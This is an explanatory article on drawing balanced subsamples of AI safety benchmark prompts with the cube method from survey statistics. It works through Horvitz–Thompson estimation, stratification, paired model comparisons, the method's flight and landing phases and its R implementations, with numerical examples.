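# Balanced sampling with the cube method for choosing benchmark items and comparing AI models

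## Estimating a safety gap from part of a benchmark

The cube method, published by Jean-Claude Deville and Yves Tillé in 2004, is an algorithm from survey statistics for drawing random samples. Its samples are close to balanced, meaning their weighted totals on features known in advance, such as the number of homes or taxable income, come close to the totals for the whole population. *Balanced Sampling*, a methods note by Costa and Merly-Alpa from the French statistical office Insee, describes how the office used the method to choose the zones from which household surveys then drew dwellings.

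A benchmark for AI models is similarly a finite population of prompts, and its makers usually know a good deal about each prompt before any model answers it. An evaluator who can run only part of the benchmark might use the surveyors' method to draw a part that resembles the whole. In a safety benchmark, each prompt, or *item*, invites the model to do something it should not do, such as explain how to build a weapon, and a grader marks the answer safe or unsafe. A model's *unsafe rate* is the share of items it answers unsafely. The *safety gap* between two models is the difference between their unsafe rates over the whole benchmark, and it is usually the number people want. Miller (2024) points out in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that a score has little meaning until it is compared with other models' scores.

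### Why evaluators run only some of the items

Developers test models while choosing between versions in training, test again at each release to catch regressions, and continue testing after deployment. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) list these occasions in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* and add that each evaluation is becoming more expensive, because newer models use more computation per answer and specialized answers need expert graders.

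Grading is often the tighter limit. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, consider the common case where a team can score every response by machine but can pay people to read only some of them. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, acknowledge that human grading usually gives the best ground truth but don't use it routinely because it does not scale. They did buy human labels to tune their automatic grader, with three raters judging each response. At that rate, comparing two models on a 4,000-item benchmark would take 24,000 human judgments, and each later release would take another 12,000. Using a tenth of the items would reduce these numbers to 2,400 and 1,200.

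An evaluator can run the whole benchmark instead of sampling from it if the answers are short and a cheap automatic grader is accurate enough. But that accuracy is in doubt, because Ghosh and colleagues name errors by the automatic grader as the largest source of uncertainty they have seen in their own scores.

### What the makers know about each item

AILuminate is a good example of how much information comes with a prompt. It is a family of benchmarks run by the industry consortium MLCommons, with more than 24,000 test prompts per language and public results in English and French. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that several frontier models earned "Good" or "Very Good" grades under ordinary conditions, and that every model tested did worse under deliberate attack.

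Version 1.0 has 12,000 English prompts for practice and another 12,000, kept secret, for official grading. Each set has 1,000 prompts in each of 12 hazard categories, from violent crime to unqualified medical advice. Within each category, some prompts imitate a naive user and others imitate a user who knows a few tricks for getting around safety training. Three suppliers wrote roughly equal numbers of prompts. Each prompt is labelled with its original language and whether a language model wrote or translated any of it. MLCommons also encouraged suppliers to label tense, mood, grammatical person, ambiguity and rhetorical style. Anyone can add the prompt's length, or a numerical summary of its meaning from a text-embedding model. Each of these properties is a *feature*, meaning a property known for every item before any model runs.

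Features matter to the extent that they predict unsafe answers, and they clearly do in SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of refusals. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) has 440 base prompts, ten in each of 44 categories, and 8,800 more made by rewriting each base prompt in 20 ways, such as a question, slang, Morse code or Tamil. The team ran 56 models on the base prompts but, for lack of computing power, only some of them on the rewrites. On average, the 56 models complied with about a tenth of the harassment requests, while most of them readily gave legal advice. Technical wording raised compliance by 8 to 19 percentage points in all eight models with reported results on the rewrites.

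Some prompt features raise one model's compliance rate and lower another's. Gemma-7b complied with 18% of the base prompts and Mistral-7b with 67%. After translation into Malayalam, Gemma's rate rose to 73% and Mistral's fell to 9%, because Mistral handles the language poorly. A sample with too many Malayalam prompts would therefore overstate Gemma's compliance rate and understate Mistral's, and could even reverse their order.

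### Drawing a sample from a finite list

Survey statisticians call the complete list a *finite population* and number its members from 1 to N. Tillé and Wilhelm (2016), in *Probability Sampling Designs*, set out the theory in a form that fits a benchmark without alteration. Each item k has an outcome yₖ, equal to 1 if the model's answer is unsafe and 0 if it is safe, which nobody knows until someone runs and grades the item. The evaluator adopts a rule for drawing items at random, and the rule gives each item an *inclusion probability* πₖ, the chance that item k enters the sample. The *Horvitz–Thompson estimator* of the total number of unsafe answers weights each sampled item by one over that chance:

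Ŷ = Σ yₖ / πₖ, summed over the items in the sample.

An item with a one-in-ten chance of selection counts for ten. If every item has a nonzero chance of selection, the estimator is unbiased, which means its average over all samples the rule could produce is the true total. Dividing the estimated total by N gives an estimate of the unsafe rate.

An evaluator draws only once, though, so the average is not much comfort. The *sampling variance* measures how widely the estimate would scatter if the evaluator drew the item set again and again by the same rule, and the standard error is its square root. The variance depends on which items tend to turn up together. Write πₖₗ for the chance that items k and l both enter the sample. For a sample of fixed size,

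Var(Ŷ) = −½ ΣΣ (yₖ/πₖ − yₗ/πₗ)² (πₖₗ − πₖπₗ), summed over all k ≠ l.

A pair of items with different outcomes adds to the variance if the sampling rule tends to keep them out of the same sample, and reduces it if the rule tends to select them together. Every improvement on plain random sampling uses this fact. The evaluator makes items that look alike less likely to be selected together, so that items that differ are more likely to be.

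*Simple random sampling* ignores the features and gives every set of n items the same chance. Each inclusion probability is then n/N, the estimated unsafe rate is just the rate in the sample, and its variance reduces to

(1 − n/N) × S²/n,

where S² is the variance of the outcomes over the whole list. The factor 1 − n/N shrinks to zero as the sample grows to take in the entire benchmark, since nothing then remains to guess.

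*Stratification* is the oldest way to use features. The evaluator splits the list into non-overlapping groups, or strata, and draws a simple random sample of nₕ items from the Nₕ items in stratum h. If each stratum gets its proportional share of the sample, every item keeps the inclusion probability n/N (apart from rounding) and the variance becomes

(1 − n/N)/n × Σ (Nₕ/N) Sₕ²,

where Sₕ² is the variance inside stratum h. Differences between strata drop out. How much that saves depends on the outcome, and with rare yes-or-no outcomes it can be surprisingly little. Suppose a model answers unsafely on 14% of the items in one half of a benchmark and 2% in the other, for 8% overall. The variance over the whole list is 0.0736, the average variance inside the halves is 0.0700, and stratifying removes about 5% of the sampling variance, although one half is seven times as dangerous as the other.

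Each added feature also multiplies the number of strata. In one AILuminate set, hazard, user type and supplier make 12 × 2 × 3 = 72 cells. Adding five style labels with two values each would bring the count to 2,304, too many for a sample of 400 to include an item from every cell. Balanced sampling is less demanding because it sets no quota for each combination. *In Search of the Most Balanced Sampling Design* (Hasler, Eustache and Tillé, 2026) defines a sample as balanced when the Horvitz–Thompson estimate of the total for each chosen feature equals the known total.

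### A gap of three points

Suppose a benchmark has N = 4,000 items and the evaluator can pay to test n = 400 of them. A tenth is a realistic fraction, since MLCommons released 1,200 of its 12,000 practice prompts as a free public set. Model A is unsafe on 8% of the items and model B on 5%, and their failures partly overlap.

| Result on the item | Items in the benchmark | Share | Expected in a sample of 400 | A minus B |
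|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A unsafe | 200 | 5% | 20 | +1 |
| Only B unsafe | 80 | 2% | 8 | −1 |
| Both unsafe | 120 | 3% | 12 | 0 |
| Neither unsafe | 3,600 | 90% | 360 | 0 |

The safety gap is 3 points. If both models answer the same 400 items, the evaluator can take the difference item by item and treat it as a single outcome dₖ, which is +1, −1 or 0. Its mean is 0.03 and the mean of its square is 0.07, so its variance is 0.07 − 0.03² = 0.0691. Under simple random sampling the standard error of the estimated gap is

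√(0.9 × 0.0691/400) ≈ 0.0125, or about 1.25 points.

If each model had received its own independent sample of 400 items, the two variances would add. They are 0.08 × 0.92 = 0.0736 for A and 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 for B, for a total of 0.1211 and a standard error of about 1.65 points. The usual 95% interval around an estimate of 3 points runs from 0.6 to 5.4 with shared items and from −0.2 to 6.2 with separate ones, so only the shared-item interval rules out the models being equally safe. With separate samples, the evaluator would need about 650 items per model to match the precision of 400 shared items.

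The gain comes from the items on which both models fail. Miller writes the variance of the difference as the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance. Here the covariance is 0.03 − 0.08 × 0.05 = 0.026, a correlation of 0.44. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) states that the paired error is smaller only when the correlation is positive. If A and B never failed on the same item, sharing items would slightly increase the standard error, to 1.70 points. In practice models tend to fail on the same questions, so sharing items nearly always reduces the error, but the size of the reduction varies considerably. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) measures changes in the accuracy of vision models as images deteriorate. Its paired variance is about a third of the unpaired variance for digital corruptions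 and 0.87 of it on one of the other image sets, compared with 0.57 in the example here.

Published results also make the example's numbers plausible. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on many evaluations the variance of the paired difference is close to the variance of one model's own score. In the example, the variance of the paired difference is 0.0691 and the variance of model A's score is 0.0736. However, Wang's rule of thumb is based on evaluations such as mathematics and coding, and it could fail for two models with very different safety training.

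The example assumes that each model gives one fixed answer per item and that the grader's verdict is correct. Real models answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next. Wang calls this prediction noise and finds that, in paired comparisons, it typically exceeds the noise from the choice of questions. When only one answer per item is recorded, prediction noise appears as variation between items that no feature of the prompt can predict, which limits how much any method of choosing items can improve the estimate.

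AILuminate grades a model by dividing its unsafe rate by that of a reference system. A ratio from 0.5 to 1.5 earns "Good", and one from 1.5 to 3 earns "Fair". If B were the reference, A's ratio would be 1.6 and its grade "Fair". Lowering A's unsafe rate by half a percentage point would put it on the boundary with "Good", and the standard error of the gap between the two models is more than twice that. The estimate also depends on very few items, because only about 28 of the 400 separate the models. We expect only A to be unsafe on 20 of these and only B on 8, a difference of 12 items with a standard error of 5.

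### The benchmark's gap and the wider gap

The 3-point gap applies to 4,000 particular prompts. With a few exceptions that Wang allows, such as a driving-theory test with published questions, most users of a benchmark want to know how the models compare on all the prompts it represents. Miller therefore treats the questions as random draws from an infinite, unseen "super-population". Ghosh and colleagues include among their sources of uncertainty the chance that a set of prompts may happen to suit one system better than another.

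The two targets need different error bars. The factor of 0.9 applies only to the benchmark's own gap, so anyone estimating the wider gap has to drop it. Even a full run of all 4,000 items would leave some error in the wider gap, because the benchmark is limited in size. This error can matter. According to *evalci* (2026), the paper behind a software library for such calculations, a two-point difference in accuracy on a few thousand items is often within the noise.

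Research on choosing items mostly aims for the narrower target, which is to recover the result that the full pool would have given. Both 2026 papers on more efficient evaluation, one on active testing and one on automatic scores, define success this way, and the cube method has the same aim. It may bring results on 400 items closer to results on all 4,000, but it can't correct flaws in the 4,000. Xie and colleagues examined ten earlier safety datasets and found that self-harm was represented about a third as often as fraud. A perfectly balanced sample from such a collection would underrepresent self-harm to the same degree.

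### Could a better draw shrink the error?

For the benchmark's own gap, the practical question is whether choosing the 400 shared items differently would reduce the 1.25 points enough to justify the trouble. One proposal is to balance the sample on the items' features. Costa and Merly-Alpa explain that if the outcome is a linear function of the features plus a residual, balancing on those features removes the linear part from the sampling variance and leaves only the residual.

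Others would use a few simple strata, or correct the estimate after the draw. The study of human evaluation with automatic scores by Liu and colleagues favors simple strata. After they sorted responses into ten bins by automatic score, the best fixed correction they tried reduced the mean squared error by only another 1 to 5% in their main comparisons.

A third group of researchers prefers to choose items using earlier models' results, because they think past answers reveal more about a prompt than its labels do. Ai2's *BenchMIRT*, which audits benchmarks prompt by prompt so that researchers can build smaller ones, is part of this work. No published study appears to have tried the cube method on language-model benchmark items, so most of the evidence for judging the three positions comes from surveys, randomized experiments and studies of data labeling.

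## How the cube method draws a balanced sample

### Twenty-nine Italian districts

Statisticians wanted balanced samples long before they knew how to draw them at random. Deville and Tillé (2004), who introduced the cube method in *Efficient balanced sampling*, trace the idea to Anders Kiaer, who argued in 1896 for samples that match the known averages of a population. The best-known early attempt came from Italy, where in November 1926 the national statistical institute had to clear the rooms where it stored the household forms of the 1921 census. It usually destroyed such forms after publishing the results, but this time it decided to keep about 15% of them for later research.

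In *Di una applicazione del metodo rappresentativo all'ultimo censimento italiano della popolazione*, Gini and Galvani (1929) explain that they decided to save all the census forms from 29 of Italy's 214 districts because the institute had already sorted the forms by place. They calculated that 29 districts drawn at random would have only about an 8% chance of matching the national average income to within 1.5%, and concluded that choosing the districts themselves would work better.

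They picked seven features to match: the rates of births, deaths and marriages, the share of men in farming, the share of people living in built-up places, average income and altitude. They ranked the districts by birth rate, took every tenth one and added a few with large or medium-sized cities. This matched the national birth rate very well and the other features badly. So they added and swapped districts by hand, checking the averages after each change, until they settled on 29. The averages for births, deaths, marriages and altitude came within 1.5% of the national figures, income within 5%, and the other two within 10%.

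Gini and Galvani then checked features they had not tried to match. Natural increase, which is births minus deaths, was off by only 2%. Population density was off by more than 11%, and the sample had none of the most crowded districts, such as Naples and Milan. They had expected natural increase to match better, because a sample that matches the averages of some features also matches the average of any linear function of them. Natural increase is a linear function of births and deaths, but density is not a linear function of the seven matched features. The sample also misrepresented how features vary together. Of the 36 correlations between pairs of features, 32 were off by more than 10%.

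Neyman (1934), in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, used this case to argue against hand-picked samples in general. An estimate from such a sample is accurate only if certain assumptions about the population hold, and checking them would require the survey that sampling is meant to avoid. A random sample needs no such assumptions, because the rule for drawing it determines how often its error exceeds a given size. Neyman also objected to using a few huge units, which he compared to staking £100 on a single bet. He recommended stratified random sampling with small units, and suggested that the 214 districts could have served as strata. On his advice, the Institute for Social Problems in Warsaw surveyed Polish workers by drawing 1,621 small areas at random from 113 strata.

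### Redrawing until the sample balances

Neyman's criticism of choosing by hand does not rule out drawing at random among the samples that balance, and the statistician Frank Yates held that a balanced sample is satisfactory only if it is also random. Langel and Tillé (2011) describe Yates's procedure in *Corrado Gini, a pioneer in balanced sampling and inequality theory*. The statistician draws a random sample and then one extra unit, which replaces the first unit in the sample if the swap improves the balance. The statistician then draws another extra unit to test against the next unit in the sample, and continues until the balance is good enough. Jaroslav Hájek's simpler version is to draw whole samples one after another and keep the first that balances. Statisticians call such methods *rejective sampling*.

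Tillé (2011), in *Ten years of balanced sampling with the cube method*, names two drawbacks of rejective sampling. It can be very slow when there are several features. If a random sample had a 50% chance of being close enough on each of 20 unrelated features, only about one draw in a million would pass on all 20. Rejective sampling also changes the inclusion probabilities, raising them for units near the population average and lowering them for unusual units.

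For example, suppose three prompts are drawn from five, which have 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 words, and each should have an inclusion probability of 3/5. A sample balances on length if its three prompts total 900 words. Only two samples do, one with prompts of 100, 300 and 500 words and the other with prompts of 200, 300 and 400 words. Redrawing until the sample balances therefore always selects the 300-word prompt and selects each of the others half the time. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator still weights every selected prompt by 5/3, so on average it counts the 300-word prompt too heavily and the others too lightly.

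Keeping every probability at 3/5 means accepting some samples that do not quite balance. One rule is to draw the 200-, 300- and 400-word prompts together with probability 0.4, and each of these three sets with probability 0.2: 100, 300 and 500 words; 100, 200 and 500 words; 100, 400 and 500 words. Every prompt then enters 60% of samples, and the total length is exactly right 60% of the time and off by 100 words otherwise. The cube method likewise keeps the inclusion probabilities exact and gets as close to balance as they allow.

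Rejective sampling is still a strong alternative. Computers can redraw samples quickly, and Tillé reports Wayne Fuller's result that estimates using the original probabilities are still efficient, even though redrawing changes those probabilities. Tillé also cites simulations by Jason Legg and Cindy Yu in which rejective sampling and the cube method performed equally well. The cube method's advantage is that its estimates are unbiased by construction, at any sample size.

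### The balancing equations

Suppose the evaluator has p features, and let xₖ be the list of their values for item k. A sample balances if

Σ xₖ/πₖ over the items in the sample = Σ xₖ over all N items.

Each feature has one such equation, with the Horvitz–Thompson estimate of its total on the left and the true total on the right. In the earlier example of 400 items drawn from 4,000, if the 4,000 prompts contain 200,000 words in total, a sample balanced on length must contain 20,000 words.

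Fixed-size sampling and stratified sampling are special cases of balanced sampling. If the feature is the inclusion probability πₖ, every selected item adds πₖ/πₖ = 1 to the left side, which therefore equals the number of items in the sample. The right side is the sum of the inclusion probabilities, 400 in the example, so balancing on πₖ fixes the sample size. For stratification, the evaluator gives each stratum a feature equal to 1 for its own items and 0 for all others. If stratum h has Nₕ items, each with inclusion probability nₕ/Nₕ, every item selected from it adds Nₕ/nₕ to the left side. That side reaches the required total, Nₕ, when the sample contains exactly nₕ items from the stratum.

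These 0-or-1 features can overlap, because a prompt can belong to a hazard category, a user type and a supplier at once. If the 4,000 prompts carry the AILuminate labels that made 2,304 cells under stratification, balancing on each label separately needs only 20 features: 12 for hazards, one for user type, two for supplier and five for style. User type needs only one because the hazard features already fix the sample size, so a sample with the right number of naive-user prompts also has the right number of the others.

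Often no sample satisfies all the equations. For example, a hazard category with 333 prompts should supply 33.3 of the 400, but the sample can contain only 33 or 34. Tillé calls this the rounding problem. It also occurs in ordinary stratification, where survey designers round the stratum sizes. The cube method has two phases because of this problem.

### A slice through a cube

The cube method gets its name from representing each possible sample as a corner of a cube. A sample from N items can be written as a list of N numbers, with 1 for each selected item and 0 for each of the others. With three items, the eight possible lists, from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1), are the corners of a cube. With N items, the lists are the 2ᴺ corners of an N-dimensional cube. The list of inclusion probabilities is a point inside this cube, since each probability lies between 0 and 1. The method draws a sample by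 moving randomly from that point to a corner. Each item is selected with its intended probability if the average of the corners, weighted by the chance of reaching each, equals the starting point.

The balancing equations restrict where the random walk can go. Each of the p equations is linear, so together they cut a flat slice of dimension N − p through the N-dimensional cube, and the starting point lies in this slice. Costa and Merly-Alpa illustrate the case of three items with inclusion probability 2/3 and a fixed sample size of two. The slice is then a triangle with corners (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). These are also corners of the cube, so an exactly balanced sample is always possible in this case.

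If the inclusion probabilities are 1/2 instead, the expected sample size is 1.5 and the slice is a hexagon. Its corners are points such as (1, 1/2, 0), where one item is in, one is out and one is still undecided. None of them is a corner of the cube, because no sample contains one and a half items. The method can always reach a corner of the slice while keeping the balance exact. If that corner is not also a corner of the cube, the method has to leave the slice to finish.

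### The flight phase

The *flight phase* is the journey to a corner of the slice. To describe it, collect the features in a matrix A with p rows and N columns, where column k holds the values xₖ/πₖ. The balancing equations hold as long as A multiplied by the current list of probabilities gives the known totals. A change in the probabilities along a direction u leaves those totals alone if Au = 0. Mathematicians call the set of all such directions the *kernel* of A. Beginning with the inclusion probabilities π, the algorithm repeats three operations:

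1. Choose a direction u in the kernel of A that is not zero everywhere but is zero for every item already decided, meaning every item whose probability has reached 0 or 1.
2. Find λ₁, the largest step forward along u that keeps every probability between 0 and 1, and λ₂, the largest step backward.
3. Move to π + λ₁u with probability λ₂/(λ₁ + λ₂), or to π − λ₂u with probability λ₁/(λ₁ + λ₂).

The longer step thus gets the smaller probability, and the two possible moves cancel on average:

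λ₂/(λ₁ + λ₂) × λ₁u − λ₁/(λ₁ + λ₂) × λ₂u = 0.

Because no move changes an item's probability on average, the chance that the item ends at 1 equals its initial inclusion probability. Each move goes as far as possible within the cube, so at least one more item reaches 0 or 1 and stays there. The flight phase therefore ends after at most N moves.

Tillé traces a short flight for four items with inclusion probabilities of 0.5 and a fixed sample size of two. The sample size is the only constraint, so a direction is allowed if its entries sum to zero. Along u = (1, 1, 1, −3), the forward and backward steps both have length 1/6, so they are equally likely. In Tillé's example, the flight moves forward to (2/3, 2/3, 2/3, 0), which excludes the fourth item. Along the next direction, (2, −1, −1, 0), it can move 1/6 forward to (1, 1/2, 1/2, 0) or 1/3 backward to (0, 1, 1, 0). The forward step is half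 as long and therefore twice as likely, so the first item enters the sample with probability 2/3, equal to its current value. The flight moves forward again, and a final coin toss between the second and third items gives the sample (1, 0, 1, 0).

The flight phase stops when no allowed direction remains, which leaves at most p items undecided. If more than p items were undecided, the columns of A for those items would form a matrix with more columns than rows. Such a matrix always has a direction in its kernel, so the flight could continue. In the example with 4,000 prompts and 20 features, the flight phase decides at least 3,980 prompts with the balance still exact.

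### The landing phase

The flight can end with an item still undecided, as in Tillé's example with five items. Each has inclusion probability 0.5, so the expected sample size is 2.5. The flight moves from (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) to (0.625, 0, 0.625, 0.625, 0.625), then to (0.5, 0, 0.5, 1, 0.5), (1, 0, 0.25, 1, 0.25) and finally (1, 0, 0.5, 1, 0). The numbers add up to 2.5 at every point, but the third item can't move any further because no other undecided item is left to offset the change in the total. The *landing phase* settles such cases. Here, a coin toss decides whether to include the third item, which gives a sample of two or three items and keeps that item's inclusion probability at 0.5.

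When several items are undecided, there are two main ways to land. One is to list every possible way of deciding them and give each a penalty, such as the sum of the squared percentage errors in the feature totals. Linear programming, a standard optimization method, then assigns each possibility a probability so that the expected penalty is as low as possible and each item keeps its current probability of selection. The problem doubles in size with each undecided item but does not grow with the length of the benchmark. Costa and Merly-Alpa note that 19 constraints allow about 500,000 possible samples. Tillé gives 20 features as the practical limit, although in 2004 Deville and Tillé found more than ten undecided items too many for their software.

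The other way is to drop a feature. Removing that constraint opens a new direction, and the flight resumes until no direction is left. The algorithm then drops another feature, repeating the process until it has decided every item. This works for any number of features, but Costa and Merly-Alpa warn that the features dropped early may end up poorly balanced. Deville and Tillé therefore tell users to rank the features and drop the least important first. An evaluator comparing models would probably keep sample size and hazard category until the end and drop a style label early.

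The remaining error is small if the sample is large compared with the number of features, and the limits on its size matter mainly when an evaluator tries to balance very many features. Deville and Tillé simulated samples of 25 from 100 units numbered 1 to 100, balancing on the unit's number. Estimates of the population average, 50.5, had a standard error of 1.17 with the cube method and 5.02 with simple random sampling.

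### Eight items and two empty combinations

A sample can be exactly balanced on each feature and still have an uneven mix of feature combinations. Suppose an evaluator has eight prompts, each written in English or French and imitating a naive or skilled user, with two prompts for each of the four combinations. Each prompt has an inclusion probability of 1/2, and the evaluator balances on sample size, the number of French prompts and the number of skilled-user prompts. A balanced sample therefore has four prompts, of which two are French and two imitate a skilled user.

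For the first move, take one prompt from each combination and use the direction

+1 for English naive, −1 for English skilled, −1 for French naive, +1 for French skilled.

The entries sum to zero, so the expected sample size does not change. The two French entries cancel, as do the two skilled ones, so the direction is in the kernel. The forward and backward steps both have length 1/2. The forward step selects the English naive and French skilled prompts and rejects the other two, and the backward step does the opposite. Applying the same direction to the remaining four prompts decides those too, so no landing phase is needed. The possible results are as follows.

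| Moves | English naive | English skilled | French naive | French skilled | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both forward | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1/4 |
| Both backward | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1/4 |
| One of each | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

Every row has four prompts, two of them French and two from skilled users, and every prompt has the intended selection probability of 1/2. Half of all draws still leave two of the four combinations of language and skill empty. The equations constrain the number of French prompts and the number of skilled-user prompts, but not how many prompts are both.

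Whether this matters depends on how the model fails. If it answers every French prompt unsafely and every English prompt safely, its true unsafe rate is 50%, and every sample in the table gives exactly 50%. Under simple random sampling, the standard error would be 18.9 percentage points. If the model instead fails only when a skilled user writes in French, the true rate is 25%, and the three rows of the table give estimates of 50%, 0% and 25%. The estimator is still unbiased, but its standard error is 17.7 points, slightly higher than the 16.4 points under simple random sampling. Balancing reliably reduces error only for outcomes that are close to a linear function of the chosen features, which is also why Gini and Galvani had trouble with population density.

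An evaluator who suspects such a failure can add a feature equal to 1 for French skilled-user prompts and 0 for the rest. The four equations then force one prompt from each combination, which is ordinary stratification, and the error disappears. In *Revisiting Randomization with the Cube Method*, Davezies, Hollard and Vergara Merino (2024) use the method to divide participants in randomized trials between treatment and control. They show that stratification, which tries to match every combination of features at once, is infeasible in finite samples for more than a few features. They regard it as a strength of the cube method that researchers can match only the averages and combinations that seem important.

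The balancing equations do not fix the directions of the moves, and the choice of directions affects which samples can be drawn. Of the 70 ways to choose four prompts from eight, 18 satisfy all three equations, and 16 of those include one prompt from each combination. The moves above can reach only four of the 18, and two of those four leave some combinations empty. If all 18 were equally likely, only one draw in nine would leave combinations empty, and the standard error for the model that fails on French skilled-user prompts would fall from 17.7 points to 8.3. Tillé therefore recommends choosing the directions at random or shuffling the list before the draw. Tillé and Wilhelm hold as a general principle that a design should be as random as its restrictions permit, and they note that a very large number of samples usually remains possible even under several constraints.

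### The fast version and the software

In the original algorithm, each move required a calculation on the whole matrix A, and total computation grew with the square of the number of items. An early program could handle up to 50,000 items and 30 features. Chauvet and Tillé (2006), in *A fast algorithm of balanced sampling*, reduced this growth to linear, which made it feasible to sample from lists of several hundred thousand items.

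In *Enhanced Cube Implementation For Highly Stratified Population*, Jauslin, Eustache and Tillé (2021) describe an algorithm that works on only p + 1 undecided items at a time, then extend it to populations with hundreds of strata. The part of the matrix for these items has one more column than it has rows, so its kernel contains a direction. Adding zeros for all the other items makes this a valid direction for the full list. After each move, the algorithm replaces the items it has just decided with the next ones on the list.

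The fast version works through the list in order, so it can run without holding all the data in memory. Chauvet and Tillé ran it on 313,702 units with about 100 features, according to the MaRDI portal's summary of *A fast algorithm for balanced sampling* (2007). Tillé says the running time is proportional to N × p². For 4,000 prompts (N) and 20 features (p), that product is 1.6 million, which a laptop can handle easily.

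Shuffling also reduces the share of draws with empty combinations in the eight-prompt example from 50% to about 11%. With three constraints, the fast version looks at four prompts at a time. If two of them come from the same combination, it can select one and drop the other, and the sample ends up with one prompt from each combination. The direction that can empty two combinations arises only if the first four prompts all come from different combinations. This happens in 16 of 70 shuffles, and two combinations end up empty in half of those.

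Two free packages for the statistical language R implement the cube method. The `samplecube` function in the `sampling` package takes a matrix with one row per item and one column per feature, along with a list of inclusion probabilities. It returns 1 for each selected item and 0 for the rest. R Documentation's *Sample cube method* describes two other settings. The first controls whether the function shuffles the items (the default), keeps their order or sorts them. The second sets the landing method, which either uses linear programming (the default) or drops features.

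The BalancedSampling package has a similar function, `cube`, which uses the fast flight phase. Prentius explains in its documentation, *The Cube method*, that users must include the inclusion probabilities as the first balancing feature to get a fixed sample size. A user who supplies only prompt length and a language label, for example, will get samples of varying size. A companion function for stratified samples adds the probabilities automatically.

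For the 4,000-prompt benchmark, the evaluator would supply 4,000 inclusion probabilities of 0.1 and a table with 4,000 rows and 20 columns. Text labels have to become columns of zeros and ones, but numerical features such as length can go in as they are. If the table includes the inclusion probabilities as a column, one of the 12 hazard columns is redundant, because the other 11 and the sample size determine it.

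The same setup can produce several item sets. When all inclusion probabilities are equal, the items left over after a balanced draw are also balanced, so the evaluator can draw another sample from them. Insee used this property for the French census. It divided the municipalities with fewer than 10,000 inhabitants into five balanced groups and surveys one group each year. An evaluator could likewise divide 4,000 prompts into ten sets of 400 and use a new set for each release of a model. With unequal probabilities, the leftover items are generally not balanced. For their household surveys, the French statisticians drew areas with probabilities proportional to size. When some regions later asked for more areas, the statisticians had to choose them from an unbalanced remainder.

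## The case for balancing the draw

The main argument for balancing is that error in the estimate then comes only from the part of the outcome that the features fail to predict. Supporters add that balancing avoids badly lopsided samples and that every item keeps the weight it had before the draw. The evaluator doesn't need to know in advance how the features relate to the outcome to get these benefits.

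### What is left after balancing

Suppose each of the N items has the same inclusion probability, n/N, and the features include a constant, which fixes the sample size. Now imagine running the whole benchmark and finding the linear function of the features that fits the outcomes best by least squares. Each outcome then splits into a fitted part and a residual:

yₖ = b·xₖ + eₖ.

The error of the Horvitz–Thompson estimate splits in the same way:

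Ŷ − Y = b·(X̂ − X) + (Ê − E).

Here X̂ and Ê are the estimated totals of the features and the residuals, and X and E are the true totals. In a balanced sample X̂ equals X, so the first term is zero whatever the coefficients b are. E is zero because least-squares residuals sum to zero when the features include a constant. The error in the estimated unsafe rate is therefore the average residual of the n sampled items.

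Because b drops out, one draw removes the linear part for every model, even if a feature such as language raises one model's unsafe rate and lowers another's.

The remaining step is an approximation. If the balanced draw picks residuals about as haphazardly as simple random sampling would, their average has the usual variance, with the residual variance in place of the full one:

Var ≈ (1 − n/N) × (1 − R²) × S²/n.

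The linear function explains a share R² of the outcome's variance over the whole benchmark, so balancing multiplies the standard error by about √(1 − R²).

The eight-prompt example shows how the approximation can fail. For the model that fails only on French prompts from skilled users, language and user skill explain two thirds of the variance, so the formula gives a standard error of 9.5 points. The true standard error was 8.3 points when all 18 balanced samples were equally likely, but 17.7 points when the algorithm could reach only four of them. The approximation needs a draw that is still highly random after balancing, which is another reason to shuffle the list first. Tillé and Wilhelm acknowledge that the cube method does not maximize entropy, their measure of this randomness, and that no general algorithm does so for balanced samples with unequal probabilities.

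### What a given R² is worth

Model A answers 8% of the benchmark's 4,000 items unsafely, and a simple random sample of 400 items estimates that rate with a standard error of 1.29 percentage points. The table shows the formula's results for three values of R². For each value, the last two columns give one pattern of failures that would produce it, assuming the features identify a risky tenth of the prompts.

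| R² | Standard error (points) | Reduction | Simple random sample with equal precision | Unsafe rate in the risky tenth | Unsafe rate elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.29 | none | 400 | 8% | 8% |
| 0.1 | 1.22 | 5% | 440 | 34% | 5% |
| 0.3 | 1.08 | 16% | 548 | 53% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 29% | 727 | 66% | 2% |

To reach an R² of even 0.1, the features must separate out a group of prompts more than six times as likely as the rest to get an unsafe answer, and that saves the evaluator only 40 items. In the earlier example of two halves with unsafe rates of 14% and 2%, R² is about 0.05 and the standard error falls by 2.5%. Yes-or-no outcomes are hard to predict because an item with a 30% chance of an unsafe answer still comes out as either 0 or 1.

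R² could be higher for a benchmark that mixes categories like those in SORRY-Bench, where models refused most harassment requests but readily gave legal advice. A benchmark that contains only serious hazards, tested on a well-trained model, probably would not have a high R². The same formula applies to the safety gap, but it uses the R² for the item-by-item difference between the two models, which may be quite different.

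### Avoiding lopsided samples

The standard error is an average over all possible draws, but an evaluator who will use one item set for a year may care more about avoiding a bad draw. Suppose the 4,000 prompts fall evenly into 12 hazard categories. A simple random sample of 400 should contain about 33 prompts from each category, but each count has a standard deviation of about 5. In roughly half of all draws, at least one category is off by more than ten prompts. Balancing on the category labels keeps all 12 counts close to 33.

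Deville and Tillé prove that the error in a balanced feature's average is at most proportional to p/n, where p is the number of features and n is the sample size. Under simple random sampling, the typical error is proportional to 1/√n. Quadrupling the sample therefore cuts the limit on a balanced sample's error to a quarter, but only halves the typical error of a simple random sample.

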